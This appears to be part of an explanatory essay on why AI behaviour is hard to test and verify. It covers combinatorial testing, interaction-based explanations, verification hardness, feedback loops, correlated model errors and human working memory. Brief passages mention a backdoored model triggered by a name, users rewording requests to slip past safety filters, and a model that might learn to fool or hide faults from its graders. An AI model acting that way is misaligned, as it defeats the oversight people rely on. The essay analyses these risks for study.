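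This saves work only if most faults involve few factors, as they seem to in ordinary software. In 2004, Richard Kuhn of the US standards agency NIST and colleagues reported on failures in medical devices, a web browser, a web server and a NASA database. One or two factors triggered 70% to 97% of the failures, depending on the system, and no failure needed more than six. But these were failures that somebody had noticed, and a fault that needs ten factors might go unnoticed for years.

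The technique doesn't transfer easily to prompts. An on-off setting has two values, but each position in a prompt can hold any of 100,000 tokens. Two positions have 10 billion combinations and each test covers only one of them, so covering all pairs would take at least 10 billion tests. Testers can instead use broader factors, such as the language, topic and tone of a request, with a handful of values for each, but they will then find only the faults that depend on those factors. Clarke and colleagues' model was trained to answer in German when a prompt contained a certain name. This fault depended on a single factor, but testers would have missed it with a covering array that left out the name.

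### Sparse interactions in language models

The closest evidence on whether language models depend on only a few factors comes from attempts to explain individual answers. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" from a film review. Methods that score each word separately rate both "never" and "fails" as positive, although neither is positive without the other.

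Suppose a model gives the sentence a score of +2 when both words are visible or both are hidden, and −2 when only one is hidden. Hiding "never" lowers the score by 4 if "fails" is visible and raises it by 4 if "fails" is hidden, so its average effect is zero. The same is true of "fails". The strength of the interaction is

(2 − (−2) − (−2) + 2) / 4 = 2

which accounts for all the variation in the score. Mathematicians call this number a Fourier coefficient, and there is one for every group of words. A text of n words has 2^n of them, but Kang and colleagues found that most are close to zero, and that the large ones usually involve fewer than five words.

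SPEX uses this sparsity to avoid checking every group. It chooses which words to hide by using an error-correcting code, which engineers use to recover a message from a noisy signal. Here the message is the important group of words, and the signal is the changes in the model's output. Earlier methods for finding interactions could handle about 20 inputs, while SPEX handles about 1,000. Its explanations predicted the model's output on randomly masked text up to 20% better than those from methods that score each input separately.

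SPEX still needs to run the model about 20,000 times to find interactions among up to five of 100 inputs. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compares this with 100^5, or 10 billion, possible interactions. That overstates the saving, because 100^5 counts the same five inputs many times in different orders. There are about 75 million distinct sets of five inputs, but 20,000 is still a tiny fraction of that.

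ProxySPEX gives equally accurate explanations with about a tenth as many runs. It relies on a further regularity, that when a group of words matters, the smaller groups inside it usually matter too. When Butler and colleagues removed one word at a time from the strongest interactions, more than 80% of the resulting groups were also among the strongest. Decision trees learn this kind of pattern easily, so ProxySPEX trains a set of them to imitate the model on masked text, then calculates the interactions from the trees. About 200 coefficients were enough to match the accuracy of the full set, but even 200 are far more than a person can keep in mind.

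The answers in these experiments depended mainly on small groups of inputs, but this doesn't show that a model's faults also depend on small groups. Each prompt needs its own explanation, and it takes thousands of runs to learn which words in the prompt mattered. Neither method looks for prompts on which the model fails.

The accuracy measure can also hide a rare fault. Suppose a model misbehaves only when ten particular words all appear. If the test hides each word half the time, all ten are visible in only one of every 1,024 masked texts, so an explanation that left out the trigger could still predict the model's output very well on average. The evidence is also narrow. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) notes that researchers have tested SPEX on only a few datasets, and mostly with small language models.

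### Why a large count does not make a search hard

A large number of cases shows only that checking them one by one is hopeless. A computer needs about 333 comparisons to find a word in an alphabetical list of 10^100 entries, because each comparison halves the remaining list. How hard a search is depends on whether the cases have a structure that someone can use.

The small network with two ReLU neurons, whose output is 3 × ReLU(2x − 4) + 2 × ReLU(−x + 5), shows how this works for AI. There are infinitely many values of x between 0 and 7, so ordinary testing can't cover them all. But the output's graph is three straight line segments that meet at x = 2 and x = 5, and each segment is highest and lowest at its ends. The outputs at 0, 2, 5 and 7 are 10, 6, 18 and 30. Those four calculations prove that the output stays between 6 and 30 throughout this range.

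In computer science, exact verification means proving that every input in a given set leads to an output in an allowed set, whereas a million tests without a failure only bound the failure rate.

The number of straight pieces grows quickly with the number of inputs. A layer of 100 ReLU neurons can produce 101 pieces with one input, 5,051 with two, and about 19 trillion with ten. With more layers the number rises further. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, give an upper limit that grows in proportion to

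n^((ℓ − 1)d)

for a network with ℓ layers, at most n neurons in each hidden layer and d inputs.

Theory suggests that no method can verify every network efficiently, even one that avoids going through the pieces one at a time. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) recounts an earlier proof that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. This means that a computer can quickly check a proposed counterexample, but a fast way to find one in any network would also quickly solve every other problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, although nobody has proved it. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that verification is this hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and one output.

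These results concern the hardest networks, and a particular network may be much easier to check. Tools called complete verifiers split a problem into more and more cases until they settle it, which can take exponential time. Incomplete verifiers use a quick approximation that sometimes gives no answer.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe an annual contest between such tools. A typical task is to prove that no change to an image within a small limit will alter an image classifier's answer. A tool gains 10 points for a correct answer, loses 150 for a wrong one and gets nothing if it runs out of time. The winner in 2026, α,β-CROWN, calculates bounds on the values in each layer. When those bounds are too loose, it splits the problem into cases. Ladner and colleagues still call the verification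 of neural networks an open problem.

Rounding causes a difficulty unrelated to the number of cases. Many verifiers treat numbers as exact, but computers round them. Near the boundary of a property, a counterexample may therefore hold on one machine and not on another.

### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

NP-completeness means that a fast general method is unlikely, but it doesn't establish how slow the best method must be. For that, computer scientists have often relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, a logic puzzle made up of conditions with three variables each, such as "a is true, or b is true, or c is false". The task is to decide whether any assignment of true and false satisfies all the conditions. With n variables, there are 2^n possible assignments. The hypothesis is that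 for some constant c greater than 0, every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps.

Froese and colleagues used this hypothesis to argue that going through a network's straight pieces one by one is "essentially optimal" for verification. In October 2026 AI systems showed that the hypothesis is false. OpenAI announced its result on 26 October in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The company's algorithm, as Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on a blog about the field, takes about

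2^(O(n log log n / √(log n)))

steps, where O stands for a constant factor. The exponent eventually falls below cn for any fixed c, which is what the hypothesis ruled out. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a separate refutation, whose core algorithm an internal Claude model found on 16 October with no human input. Both results come with proofs that a computer has checked line by line. A month later, Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reported an 18-page proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass, who had used ChatGPT extensively but credited the main ideas to themselves.

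The new algorithm brings no practical gain. Ignoring the constant factor and using base-2 logarithms, the new exponent is 0.97n for a million variables and still 0.66n for 2^100 variables. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from OpenAI's paper that the algorithm tries every assignment unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, so no computer could store such a puzzle.

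The refutation also doesn't carry over automatically to other problems. Fortnow points out that it gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, the search for the shortest route through a set of cities, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Verification could face the same obstacle, since a faster method for 3-SAT would help only if somebody could translate a network into 3-SAT without adding too many variables.

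Many theoretical claims, including the one about verification, may still be true, but ETH no longer gives a reason to believe them. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) propose going back to an older and weaker assumption, the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990. In one form, the hypothesis is that no method solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1 − ε)) steps for any fixed ε greater than 0. This would rule out an exponent of n^0.99, for example, which is about 870,000 when n is a million. The new algorithms don't contradict this hypothesis, and the paper shows that many of the old lower bounds still hold under it with very slightly smaller exponents.

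The NP-hardness of verification does not depend on ETH. Neither does another result from Froese and colleagues, which concerns networks with few inputs. They show that if FPT ≠ W[1], no method can have a running time that explodes only with the number of inputs and otherwise grows modestly with the size of the network. The refutation does not affect this standard assumption. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, uses the same assumption to recover lower bounds for several problems about graphs and sets. The refutation does remove the basis for the stronger claim that checking every piece is close to the best possible method.

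Two other hardness conjectures were disproved in the same month, as Bill Gasarch reports in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). One was that finding three numbers in a list of n that add up to zero takes about n² steps. Anthropic found a method that takes about n^1.9992, which saves roughly 1% of the steps for a million numbers, ignoring constant factors. Two years earlier, Gasarch had listed reasons for believing such conjectures, mainly that many people had tried and failed to find faster methods. He noted then that these failures aren't mathematical evidence, and they count for less now that AI systems have found faster methods.

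No one knows whether NP-complete problems have fast solutions. Gasarch's better reason for thinking they don't is that a fast method for one would solve all the others too. The case that exact verification is hard in general rests on the belief that no such method exists, not on the number of inputs a network can receive.

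## Feedback among AI systems, their users and institutions

Exact verification proves properties of a fixed network for a fixed set of inputs. Once people use an AI system, its outputs can change the inputs it later receives. Drivers react to a traffic forecast, a chatbot's answers end up in the training data of the next chatbot, and people learn to word requests so that a safety filter misses them.

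### Predictions that change what they predict

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. A video service that predicts a visitor will like a video displays it prominently, so the visitor is more likely to watch it. Traffic forecasts tend to make themselves less accurate, because drivers switch to a route when they hear it is clear. In a banking example from *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022), a prediction about a borrower determines the interest rate, which then changes the borrower's finances.

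In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting is impossible because publishing a forecast can change the outcome. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a public forecast can still come true. Let R(ŷ) be the outcome that follows when a forecaster publishes ŷ, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. If R is continuous, some forecast satisfies ŷ = R(ŷ), because an unbroken line from the left side of a square to the right side must meet the diagonal.

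Retraining on new data doesn't always lead to a forecast that comes true once people react to it. Suppose a service predicts that ŷ% of drivers will use a bridge, and (80 − 0.6ŷ)% then do. Each new forecast is the last observed figure. If the first forecast is 80%, the next figures are 32, 61, 44 and 54, and they approach 50. If drivers react twice as strongly, so that the outcome is (110 − 1.2ŷ)%, a forecast of 50% would still come true. But a first forecast of 55% leads to 44, 57, 41 and 60, and the swings keep growing.

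Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give the general condition, which Perdomo and others proved in 2020. Retraining settles down if

ε × β / γ < 1

where ε measures how far the data shift when the model changes, β measures how strongly a shift in the data changes the slope of the loss, and γ measures how sharply the loss curves around its lowest point. The distance to the final model shrinks by at least this factor in each round. In the bridge example the factor is 0.6 with the calmer drivers and 1.2 with the others. The proof requires a loss with a single lowest point, so it gives no guarantee for neural networks.

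A model that has stopped changing may still be a bad one. For example, a group of borrowers might default 10% of the time at a low interest rate and 30% of the time at a high one. A lender who predicts 30% charges the high rate and is right, and a lender who predicts 10% charges the low rate and is also right. Neither can tell from its own records that the other prediction would have come true as well. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that such predictions can match the outcomes perfectly on average while explaining none of the variation among people.

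A company can reduce its prediction errors by learning what people want or by steering them towards behaviour that is easier to predict. A low error rate alone doesn't show which it has done. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that machine learning researchers had studied only the learning, although the steering matters more to anyone worried about the power of large platforms.

### Models trained on the output of earlier models

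Language models learn largely from web text, and they now write a good deal of it. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when each model is trained on the previous model's output. They fine-tuned a Meta model with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia text. For each block of 64 tokens in that text, the tuned model then predicted the next 64, producing an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on that dataset and repeated the process.

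When the researchers kept none of the original data, the models became clearly worse at predicting real text and started to produce sentences that the first model would never have written. The researchers called this decline model collapse. When they mixed in a random 10% of the original data at each generation, the damage was minor. Press coverage mostly left out this result.

Rare things disappear first when each model learns only from the previous model's output. Suppose one sentence in 1,000 mentions a certain disease, and a model that has learned this proportion perfectly writes 1,000 sentences. The chance that none of them mentions the disease is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If that happens, a model that copies the proportions in those sentences exactly will give the disease a probability of zero, and no later generation can recover it.

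Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that most such experiments discard the old data, whereas the web keeps old pages as new ones are added. They trained sequences of small language models on simple children's stories. When each generation's stories replaced the previous ones, the loss rose. When the new stories were added to all the earlier ones, the loss stayed level or fell. The "real" stories came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the experiment tests whether keeping the original data helps, not whether human text has special value. In networks that generated faces, the error rose slowly even when all the data was kept, and details such as glasses disappeared.

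In linear models, where the mathematics is simplest, every generation adds as much error as the first if the data are replaced. If the data accumulate, the newest batch is 1/i of the data at generation i, so it moves the fitted line 1/i as far and adds 1/i² as much squared error. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also considered a purely synthetic dataset that grows at the same rate, where generation i adds 1/i as much error as the first. The table gives the total as a multiple of the first model's error.

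| Generation | Data replaced | Synthetic data only, growing | All data kept (at most) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| Eventually | no limit | no limit | 1.64 |

The last figure is π²/6, the sum of 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on. Whether an error 64% higher than the first model's counts as collapse depends on the definition. Gerstgrasser and colleagues say that collapse has been avoided, because the error has a ceiling. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) compares models trained on a mixture with models trained on the same amount of purely real data, and finds that the mixture does worse unless the synthetic share shrinks to zero. By that standard, the higher error would be collapse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one case, two teams looked at the same graph,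 in which an image generator's error doubled and then levelled off, and one called it collapse while the other called it evidence that collapse had been avoided.

Schaeffer also worked on the 2024 reply, so the 2025 paper is not neutral, but it is right that the catastrophic results depend on deleting the original data, which developers have no reason to do. A slow loss of rare material is more plausible, and Schaeffer and colleagues take it seriously.

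*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan et al., 2026) estimates that about 24% of the pages a web crawler could reach in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. That share has been rising by 8.1 percentage points a year since early 2025. It was 11.6% on the best-connected sites and 27.5% on the least connected, which include small businesses and personal pages. A developer who prefers well-connected sites would collect less AI text, but might also lose unusual material that appears nowhere else.

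*Preventing Model Collapse* (Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) proves guarantees about the minimum rate of human text needed, but describes the exact ratio as an open question. Developers can also check synthetic data before using it. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which a checked subset worked much better than unchecked data, and sometimes better than the full set of human writing. Checking is easiest where a computer can verify the answer, as in mathematics.

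Detecting AI text would not completely stop the feedback loop. *RAG Collapse* (2026) describes a writer who asks ChatGPT for the best films of all time and then writes the article by hand. A detector would correctly label the article as human writing, even though its substance came from ChatGPT.

### Safeguards to which users adapt

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) treats attacks on AI systems as another case in which a prediction changes what it predicts. A developer trains a filter on known harmful requests and releases it. People whose requests are blocked try other wordings and share the ones that work. The developer then retrains the filter on those wordings, and people look for new ones.

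Suppose the filter catches 99% of harmful requests in the old wording and 20% in the new one. Once nine in ten attackers have switched, the same filter catches only 28% of harmful requests, but a test on the old requests would still give a catch rate of 99%.

This loop is harder to stabilize than the traffic loop because attackers deliberately look for the filter's errors, while drivers are only trying to reach their destinations. Retraining may still be worthwhile if, after each round, attackers take longer to find a prompt that gets past the filter.

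People can also weaken a safeguard without meaning to. Jacob Steinhardt gives the example of the COVID-19 pandemic, when people became less cautious as case numbers fell and more cautious as they rose. As a result, each infected person infected about one other for a time, whatever governments did. Users of a reliable AI system might likewise stop checking its answers, and its rare errors would then do more harm.

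### How failures spread between networks

Feedback can also turn a small failure into a large one. Power stations need computers to control them, and the computers need electricity. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) models this mutual dependence with two random networks in which every node depends on one partner in the other network. A node works only if its partner works and it is connected to the main cluster of its own network.

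The cascade starts when some nodes in network A fail at random. Their partners in B fail too, which cuts other B nodes off from B's main cluster. Those nodes then fail, and so do their partners in A, which cuts off more of A. This continues until no more nodes fail or nothing is left.

Let p be the share of nodes that survive the initial failure, k the average number of links per node, and S the share still working at the end. For a single network and for a coupled pair, the formulas are

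single: S = p × (1 − e^(−kS))

coupled: S = p × (1 − e^(−kS))²

The bracketed term is the chance that a node has a link to the main cluster. The formula for the coupled pair squares it because a node and its partner must both have such a link. With four links per node, the formulas give these results.

| Nodes removed at the start | Still working, single network | Still working, coupled pair |
|---|---|---|
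| 0% | 98% | 96% |
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 40% | 53% | 0% |
| 70% | 9% | 0% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% |

If nodes have an average of k = 4 links, a single network breaks up when only 1/k of its nodes remain, a loss of 75%. A coupled pair breaks up when 2.4554/k remain, a loss of about 39%. The single network shrinks gradually to nothing, while the pair still has 31% of its nodes working at the threshold and none just beyond it. An operator of the pair who watched only the share of working nodes would get little warning.

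Havlin, Araújo and colleagues (2010), in *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks*, illustrate the model with Italy's blackout of September 2003. Their map shows a cascade they simulated by linking each server to the nearest power station, not the recorded failures from that night.

The model would fit AI in infrastructure if AI systems controlled power stations, those stations supplied the data centres running the AI, and neither could work without the other. It does not fit where operators can take over by hand or a data centre has its own generators. Havlin and colleagues report that when only a tenth of the nodes depend on the other network, the sudden collapse becomes a gradual decline. The model also assumes that nobody makes repairs during the cascade and that a small isolated cluster is useless, although a hospital with a generator can keep working.

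Other assumptions make the model too optimistic. Real networks are spread over land, and *Dynamics of cascades in spatial interdependent networks* (2023) notes that this makes them vulnerable to damage concentrated in one place. The model also assumes that the initial failures are independent. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) uses such cascades to argue for early and adaptable regulation, and points out that a defect in one widely used AI model can appear in every product built on it. A thousand companies that rely on the same AI model could then lose service or make the same mistake at once.

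### Different models, the same mistakes

Using models from different companies should reduce shared errors, but less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another set of questions, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. The errors of more accurate models were more similar, even when the models came from different companies and had different designs.

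Flawed test questions cause some of this agreement. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong, and found cases where the models agreed because the question was flawed. But flawed questions can't easily explain another finding by Kim and colleagues, that models from the same company agree more.

Shared errors weaken any safeguard that relies on a second opinion. If three models are each right 90% of the time and err independently, a majority vote is right 97.2% of the time. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 had the correct answer, but the models that failed chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Kim and colleagues found a similar problem when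 one model graded others. The grader scored weaker models too highly because it marked an answer correct whenever it had made the same mistake.

They also simulated a job market in which each employer used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. Even with 20 employers, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% (0.75^20) if the employers had ranked people at random. But 20 employers who all judged applicants correctly would also reject many of the same people, so only part of the models' agreement is error.

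### Groups of AI agents

When AI agents interact, a group can acquire a preference that its members don't show when tested alone. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) describes a naming game played by 24 copies of a language model. In each pairing, two randomly selected agents each chose a letter from a list of ten. They gained 100 points if they matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered its last five pairings and was not told that it belonged to a larger group. With three of the four models tested, the whole population had settled on one letter by the fifteenth "population round", a unit that covers many pairings. Groups of 200 also reached agreement.

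Some letters won much more often than others. In a simpler game with only Q and M, agents based on Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time in their first pairing, which is consistent with no preference. By their third pairing, they chose it 56.3% of the time. The bias came from how they responded to failure. An agent that had played M against Q, and then Q against M, chose M next 85% of the time. When the letters were reversed, an agent chose Q only 45% of the time. Matches on M then became more common, which led more agents to choose it.

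This is weak emergence in Bedau's sense, since the researchers could trace the group's bias to the agents' responses. But they had to test agents with a history of play, because checking only the first move would have shown no bias.

The researchers also added agents that always used the other letter, to see how many it took to overturn an established convention. The share needed ranged from 2% to 67% of the population, depending on the model and the letter, so the experiment gives no general tipping point for AI groups. The agents in each group were also copies of one model, paired at random, and the conventions were meaningless letters.

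Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, studied games in which selfish choices benefit the individual but hurt the group. They instructed three models to write strategies, some selfish and some favouring the group, and turned the strategies into computer code. A population of 512 simulated users then tended to copy whoever was earning more. They scored the final result from 0% for the worst possible total payoff to 100% for the best.

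| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Paying into a shared fund | 65% | 4% |
| Preventing a disaster if half the group contributes | 57% | 23% |
| Harvesting a resource that regrows | 91% | 15% |

The rules of the games explain part of this decline. In the shared-fund game, each contribution is doubled and divided equally among the players. A player who contributes 1 gets back 0.5 in a group of 4 but only 0.03 in a group of 64, so contributing loses a player more in the larger group, whoever is playing. The agents also couldn't communicate, build reputations or rewrite their strategies during a game. Willis and colleagues present the results as a sign of risk, not a forecast. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) adds that in experiments of this kind a model probably recognises the game from its training data, so the results may not show what it would do in an unfamiliar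 situation.

Much larger groups of AI agents now exist outside the laboratory. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) analysed over 4 million posts from about 185,000 active agents and found many of the statistical patterns seen on human sites. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that they responded strongly to social rewards, adopted the norms of their communities and enforced them on others.

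It is hard to say how much of this behaviour arose on Moltbook. The site resembles Reddit, and language models are trained on a lot of human forum text, so the agents may have learned the behaviour in training. Humans may also have written or prompted some of the posts. The naming game is better evidence that interaction itself can produce new behaviour, because the researchers measured the agents' preferences beforehand.

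### Whether such systems resist engineering

In a 2023 essay, Steinhardt argued that ordinary engineering isn't enough to control deep networks, because they are complex adaptive systems and direct attempts to control such systems tend not to work as intended. For example, a city that widens its roads may attract enough new drivers to make congestion worse.

Engineers usually depend on reliable parts, separate modules and spare components. Steinhardt thinks it is almost impossible to keep modules separate in a system whose parts adapt to each other. Spare components can even make control harder, because a behaviour may survive the removal of one of its causes. For example, when Singh and colleagues switched off the neurons that seemed to support certain moves in Othello-GPT, most of those moves stayed likely.

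One objection is that neurons, unlike drivers or companies, have no aims of their own. Steinhardt speculates that groups of neurons might come to act like agents, and compares them to a compulsion in a human brain. A stronger answer is that a deployed model belongs to a larger system that includes users, companies and other models, which do adapt.

Steinhardt proposes several remedies:

- Start training with good oversight. A model that first meets careless graders could learn to fool them and then improve gradually as the graders do.
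- Make a model safe from the start of its training, instead of relying on fine-tuning to repair it, and leave practice with outside tools until later.
- Train models to stop pursuing a goal after a certain point.
- Use a variety of models, so that they can act as checks on each other.
- Avoid self-reinforcing loops, especially those that rapidly increase a system's abilities.
- Don't build some systems at all.

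One reader objected that the argument is partly circular, because people call a system complex when they find it hard to understand, and such systems are unsurprisingly hard to control. But people can control a system without fully understanding it. A thermostat can keep a room at 20 degrees even if nobody can predict how the air will move. The claim that complex systems resist control is therefore not true by definition and needs evidence, and a list of failures chosen to illustrate it is weak evidence. Steinhardt disclosed that GPT-4 produced the essay's examples.

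The same reader objected that the examples mostly describe single attempts, whereas a city can respond to congestion with a road charge, see what happens and adjust it. This is true of many systems, but in the bridge example repeated correction worked when drivers reacted mildly and made things worse when they reacted strongly. Correction also requires that someone notices the error and that the first failure isn't disastrous. Wang and colleagues' misaligned models met those conditions, and training on a few hundred harmless examples restored their good behaviour. A model that had learned to hide its faults from graders would not meet them.

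Steinhardt's example for modularity is the US government, whose branches have gained powers beyond their original roles. The reader pointed out that the example doesn't show how much worse things would have been without any separation. The cascade model supports the reader's point, since reducing the dependence between two networks turned a sudden collapse into a gradual one. It may be impossible to divide a trained neural network into clean modules, but engineers can still limit what it controls and keep a manual alternative.

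Models from different companies often make the same errors, so variety looks harder to achieve than Steinhardt's remedy suggests. Steinhardt also acknowledges that AI systems with different goals might compete in ways that are worse for everyone. Another reader doubted that good oversight is possible once a model is much more capable than the people overseeing it. Even with current models, good oversight depends on how much of a system's behaviour a person can follow at once.

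## How many variables a developer can keep track of

Psychologists have found that working memory, where a person holds and relates items while thinking, has room for about four separate items. Most people lose track when they have to work out how more than four variables affect each other. Developers get around this limit by grouping details into familiar units, but that works only if they choose the right groups.

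### From seven items to four

The best-known estimate comes from a psychology paper, *The Magical Number Seven* (Miller, 1956). In the experiments it describes, people heard a list once and tried to repeat it. They could repeat about nine binary digits (zeros and ones), about seven ordinary digits, or about five one-syllable words.

A binary digit carries one bit of information, an ordinary digit carries 3.3 bits, and a word drawn at random from a list of 1,000 carries about ten. Seven ordinary digits carry 23 bits, so if memory could hold only a fixed amount of information, someone who can repeat seven digits could repeat only two or three of these words. Miller concluded from these results that memory is limited by the number of chunks, or familiar units, almost regardless of how much information each chunk contains.

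People can therefore remember more by making bigger chunks. Someone learning Morse code hears every dot and dash separately, then learns to hear letters, and later whole words. Miller also describes a trick for remembering 18 binary digits, which is about twice what most people can manage. The person splits them into threes and gives each possible group a number from 0 to 7:

101 000 100 111 001 110 → 5 0 4 7 1 6

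Six digits are easy to remember. The psychologist Sidney Smith practised schemes for translating digits in groups until he could repeat about 40 binary digits without error. Volunteers who had studied a scheme for only five or ten minutes improved much less, because they lost part of the next group while still translating the previous one.

Miller's estimate of seven items was rough and is probably too high for items that people can't group. *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (Cowan, 2001) reviewed experiments that prevented people from combining or rehearsing items, and found an average limit of about four chunks. A later review, *The Magical Mystery Four*, gives a range of three to five meaningful items for young adults.

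### Relating variables to each other

To predict what a program will do, a developer may need to know how the effect of one setting depends on several others, not just remember a list of settings. *How many variables can humans process?* (Halford, Baker and colleagues, 2005) tests how many variables people can relate in this way.

The participants were 30 academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science, all experienced with the kind of graph used in the experiment. Each problem showed a bar chart of invented data on an everyday topic and an incomplete description, which the participants had to complete so that it matched the chart.

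One topic was cakes. Suppose people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and the preference is stronger for carrot cake than for chocolate cake. That is a two-way interaction, because the effect of freshness depends on the flavour. If that difference between the flavours also depends on whether the cake has icing, the interaction is three-way, and a fourth variable could change the effect of the icing. The interaction order of a software fault is the same idea.

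Every variable had two values, so each extra variable doubled the number of bars in a full chart, from 4 for two variables to 32 for five. More bars take longer to read, which could have explained a fall in performance. To rule that out, Halford and colleagues compared one three-way problem with a pair of two-way problems that had the same total number of bars, and one four-way problem with a pair of three-way problems.

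Participants' accuracy and speed fell significantly between three-way and four-way interactions, and on five-way interactions they did no better than chance. They also became less confident, according to *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005), a press report on the study. The University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005) quotes one participant on the four-way problems: "Everything fell apart and I had to go back".

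A study of thirty people solving one kind of puzzle can't establish an exact limit for all thinking. Halford's further claim that people could not understand a five-dimensional world seems too strong, since mathematicians routinely prove things about spaces with five or more dimensions. They do so by writing equations and working on one part at a time, which the puzzles were designed to prevent.

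Even so, the result gives a sense of scale. When Kang and colleagues explained a language model's answers, the large interactions usually involved fewer than five words, so a person could probably understand most of them one at a time. But Butler and colleagues needed about 200 coefficients to explain one answer well. In ordinary software, some of the failures that Kuhn and colleagues counted depended on as many as six factors. A tester can find such a fault with well-chosen tests but may struggle to see why it happens.

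Halford was more worried about what people do when a task is too much for them. They may notice that they are stuck, but they may also switch to a simpler version of the task that leaves something out, and make the wrong decision. This is most likely under time pressure and in unusual combinations of circumstances, such as when a system that normally works well starts to fail.

### What experts gain from chunking, and what it hides

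Experts have the same small working memory as everyone else, but years of practice have taught them to group parts into larger chunks. They can handle systems with far more than four parts because they rarely think about the parts separately. A baker treats "cream the butter, sugar and egg" as one step. A programmer who reads a command to sort a list of customers doesn't think about the computer's comparisons and swaps.

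Chunking hides the relations between the variables it combines. *Planning Following Stroke*, a study of how patients plan, illustrates this with speed. Speed is distance divided by time, so it relates three variables. A driver can replace all three with the position of a needle on a dial. That is enough to keep to a speed limit, but the dial doesn't show how the speed would change if the same trip took twice as long. To work that out, the driver has to unpack the chunk and think about distance and time again.

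Programmers have the same problem. The engineer who corrected the delivery company's distance program thought of "distance" as a single quantity and assumed that making it more accurate could only help. To foresee the worse delivery times, the engineer would have had to think about how each program had come to produce its numbers.

Chunking also requires meaningful units. Programmers create and name the units in ordinary software, and Miller's Morse operator learns units that the sender already uses. But nobody divided a neural network into named parts, so a developer who wants to chunk it has to find a grouping that matches what the network does. Nanda and colleagues found one for the modular addition network, and a person can quite easily keep "turn the numbers into angles and add the angles" in mind. Nobody has found an equivalent for most of what a large language model does.

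### Accumulation and delay

People also make mistakes about systems small enough to fit in working memory. In *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?*, Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008) showed 173 graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology a graph of how many people entered and left a department store each minute for half an hour. All the students had studied calculus, and 71% had a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. They answered four questions.

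| Question | Right answer | Students who got it right |
|---|---|---|
| When did the most people enter? | Minute 4 | 96% |
| When did the most people leave? | Minute 21 | 95% |
| When were the most people in the store? | Minute 13 | 44% |
| When were the fewest people in the store? | Minute 30 | 31% |

The last two questions need no arithmetic. More people entered than left until minute 13, so the number in the store rose until then and fell afterwards. The area between the two lines was twice as large after minute 13 as before it, so the store ended with fewer people than it started with.

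On the third question, 29% of the students made the most common mistake and chose minute 8, when the store was filling fastest. Similarly, 30% thought the store was emptiest at minute 17, when it was emptying fastest. Cronin and colleagues call this the correlation heuristic, the assumption that a total rises and falls in step with what flows into it. But a government that reduces its deficit, for example, still adds to its debt until the deficit reaches zero.

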